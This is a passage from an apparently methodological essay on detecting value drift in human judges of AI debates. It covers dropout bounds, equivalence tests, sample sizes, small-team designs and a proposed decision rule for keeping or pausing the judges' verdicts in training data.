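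This comparison isn't quite fair because completing 12 sessions is harder than completing two surveys, and some people who missed a session may still have taken the last survey. The difference also matters little for the paper's main results, which compare one chatbot with another. But in a study that compares judges with a survey-only group, the judges will probably drop out more often.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) offers a way to bound the bias that selectively missing data can cause. Lee studied an American job training programme, where researchers could observe wages only for people who had jobs. The programme might have affected who had a job as well as what they earned.

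Applied to judges, his method works like this. Suppose 84.3% of judges and 90% of the survey-only group take the final survey. The survey-only group then contains some extra people who would have left if they had been judges. They make up (90 − 84.3)/90, or 6.3%, of those who answered. Nobody knows which people they are, so the team tries both extremes:

1. Remove the 6.3% of the survey-only group with the highest final answers, and compare the rest with the judges. This gives the highest possible effect.
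2. Put them back, remove the 6.3% with the lowest answers, and compare again. This gives the lowest possible effect.

The team can narrow the limits by ranking people on how far their final answers differ from what their baseline answers predicted. If *r* is 0.8 and these differences follow a bell curve, removing 6.3% from one end changes the group's average by about 0.08 standard deviations. If the estimated drift is 0.05, the true drift could then be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.13, even before allowing for sampling error. Recruiting more people wouldn't narrow this range, but reducing the difference in dropout to one percentage point would shrink the adjustment to about 0.02.

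According to *Trimming for Bounds on Treatment Effects with Missing Outcomes*, the method's key assumption is that the work affects dropout in only one direction. That assumption could fail if the work drives some people away while the regular pay keeps others who would otherwise have lost interest. *Generalizing trimming bounds for endogenously missing outcome data using random forests* proposes a version that uses many baseline characteristics and allows for such cases.

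The developer can reduce dropout by paying people well for the final survey even if they have stopped judging, since they can quit the job and stay in the study. It can also allow for missed weeks. CloudResearch, which runs online studies, reports that 85% of the people who started a 35-week project completed at least 32 weeks, but only 57% completed all 35. The quarterly surveys also record people's views shortly before they left. If the judges who quit after month 6 had moved further than those who stayed, the team should suspect that the final result is too low.

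### Showing that drift is small

A study that finds no significant drift hasn't shown that the judges are stable. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference between agreeable and neutral chatbots in how well people felt understood by other humans (*d* = −0.08, p = 0.295). But the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.23 to 0.07, so the agreeable chatbots could have reduced this feeling by as much as they reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives, where the effect was significant.

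To show that drift is small, the developer must first decide what counts as small. One way is to consider the effect on verdicts. If half the judges would side with the town that refused the offensive march, and their verdicts depend only on how much they support speech limits, a drift of 0.10 standard deviations towards supporting limits raises that share from 50% to 54%. A developer might accept four changed verdicts in every hundred, but that depends on how much error they are willing to tolerate in training, which can't be determined statistically.

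The team then runs an equivalence test, which checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the effect lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the test combines two tests, each at the 5% level, one for whether the drift is below 0.10 and one for whether it is above −0.10.

If the true drift is zero, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of passing is:

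***n* = 2(1 − *r*²) × ((1.645 + 1.282)/0.10)²**

With *r* = 0.8, this is about 617, slightly more than the 564 needed to detect a drift of 0.10. The 1.645 comes from the 5% level. The 1.282 corresponds to a 90% chance of passing each of the two tests, and so about an 80% chance of passing both.

A small but real drift makes the test much harder to pass:

| True drift | People needed per group |
|---|---|
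| 0 | 617 |
| 0.03 | about 910 |
| 0.05 | about 1,780 |

If the true drift is zero, showing that it is within a limit of 0.05 would take about 2,470 judges per group. A developer that wants reassurance should therefore choose its limit before recruiting anyone.

For the worked study, a reasonable target is 617 people per group after dropout. With 23% dropout, the developer would recruit about 800 people per group, or 2,400 altogether. If the estimated drift were 0.02, the 90% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.08, and the judges would pass. With 50 people per group, the interval for the same estimate would run from −0.18 to 0.22, which would give very little evidence about whether the judges are stable.

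### What a team with 30 judges can learn

Many teams will have only 30 judges. If they also recruit 30 control judges, the smallest drift they can detect is about 0.43 standard deviations. This is too large for most purposes, but the differences that remained two weeks after Lyu and colleagues' chatbot sessions were larger still, and a study of this size would probably detect effects that large.

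Control judges who only take surveys are cheap to recruit, so the team could recruit 300 of them. That lowers the smallest detectable drift to 0.32. Adding more controls would hardly lower it further, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 30 judges who judge debates. The team still has to choose those 30 at random from everyone who was willing to judge. Randomly assigning debate topics is another option.

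A small team can also look for large changes in individuals. If none of the 30 judges shows one, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar judges would. The threshold for a large change has to be strict, because noise alone would push one or two of 30 people past the usual 95% threshold. Judges who pass the stricter threshold should answer the anchors again a week later, and the team should interview them about what changed their minds. An hour's interview might explain how a judge came to care more about farm animals, which a survey of 600 people can't do.

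The 30 judges can also test the materials for a larger study, showing which anchors people recognise, how long the surveys take and why people quit. But they give only a rough idea of the required sample size. If the correlation between baseline and final answers among 30 people is 0.8, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. Detecting a drift of 0.10 could then take from 300 to 970 people per group.

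Several small teams could solve the problem by pooling their data. Twenty teams with 30 judges each could pool 600 judges if they used the same surveys and anchors and assigned judges at random within each team. They would have to agree on the questions before starting. They would also learn whether drift differs between programmes.

### A proposed decision rule

The developer should decide what it will do about each possible result before it sees any. The following rule is a proposal, and no published evidence shows that its thresholds are the right ones. It uses the difference between judges and the survey-only group after twelve months, in standard deviations:

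| Result | Proposed action |
|---|---|
| The 90% interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10 | Keep using the verdicts, and repeat the study when the debaters or topics change substantially |
| The 90% interval extends beyond those limits, and the 95% interval includes zero | Don't describe the judges as stable. Continue the surveys and recruit more people if possible |
| The 90% interval extends beyond those limits, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Stop adding new verdicts on this subject to the training data until the team understands the cause |

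If more judges than control judges drop out, the team should calculate the intervals from Lee's limits, which makes it harder to pass.

When a result leads the developer to stop using verdicts, the other measurements can help it decide what to do next. If the answer-only group has changed as much as the judges, the developer should check its mix of questions before blaming the debaters. If the judges' factual beliefs have changed but their answers to questions with stipulated facts have not, the judges have probably learned something, and their new verdicts may be better than the old ones. If the change disappears within two months after judges stop judging, the developer could give them regular breaks and use only the verdicts from the first weeks after each break.

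A lasting change is harder to deal with. The developer could ask new judges to decide a sample of the old debates and compare their verdicts with those of the experienced judges. That would show how much the choice of judges matters, but someone would still have to decide whose values the system should learn.

The rule applies to groups, so the developer shouldn't use it to dismiss individual judges whose views have changed. That would leave the developer with the people who are hardest to persuade, including those who ignore good arguments. The remaining judges would also learn to hide any change of mind, so the next survey would find less drift even if just as much had occurred.
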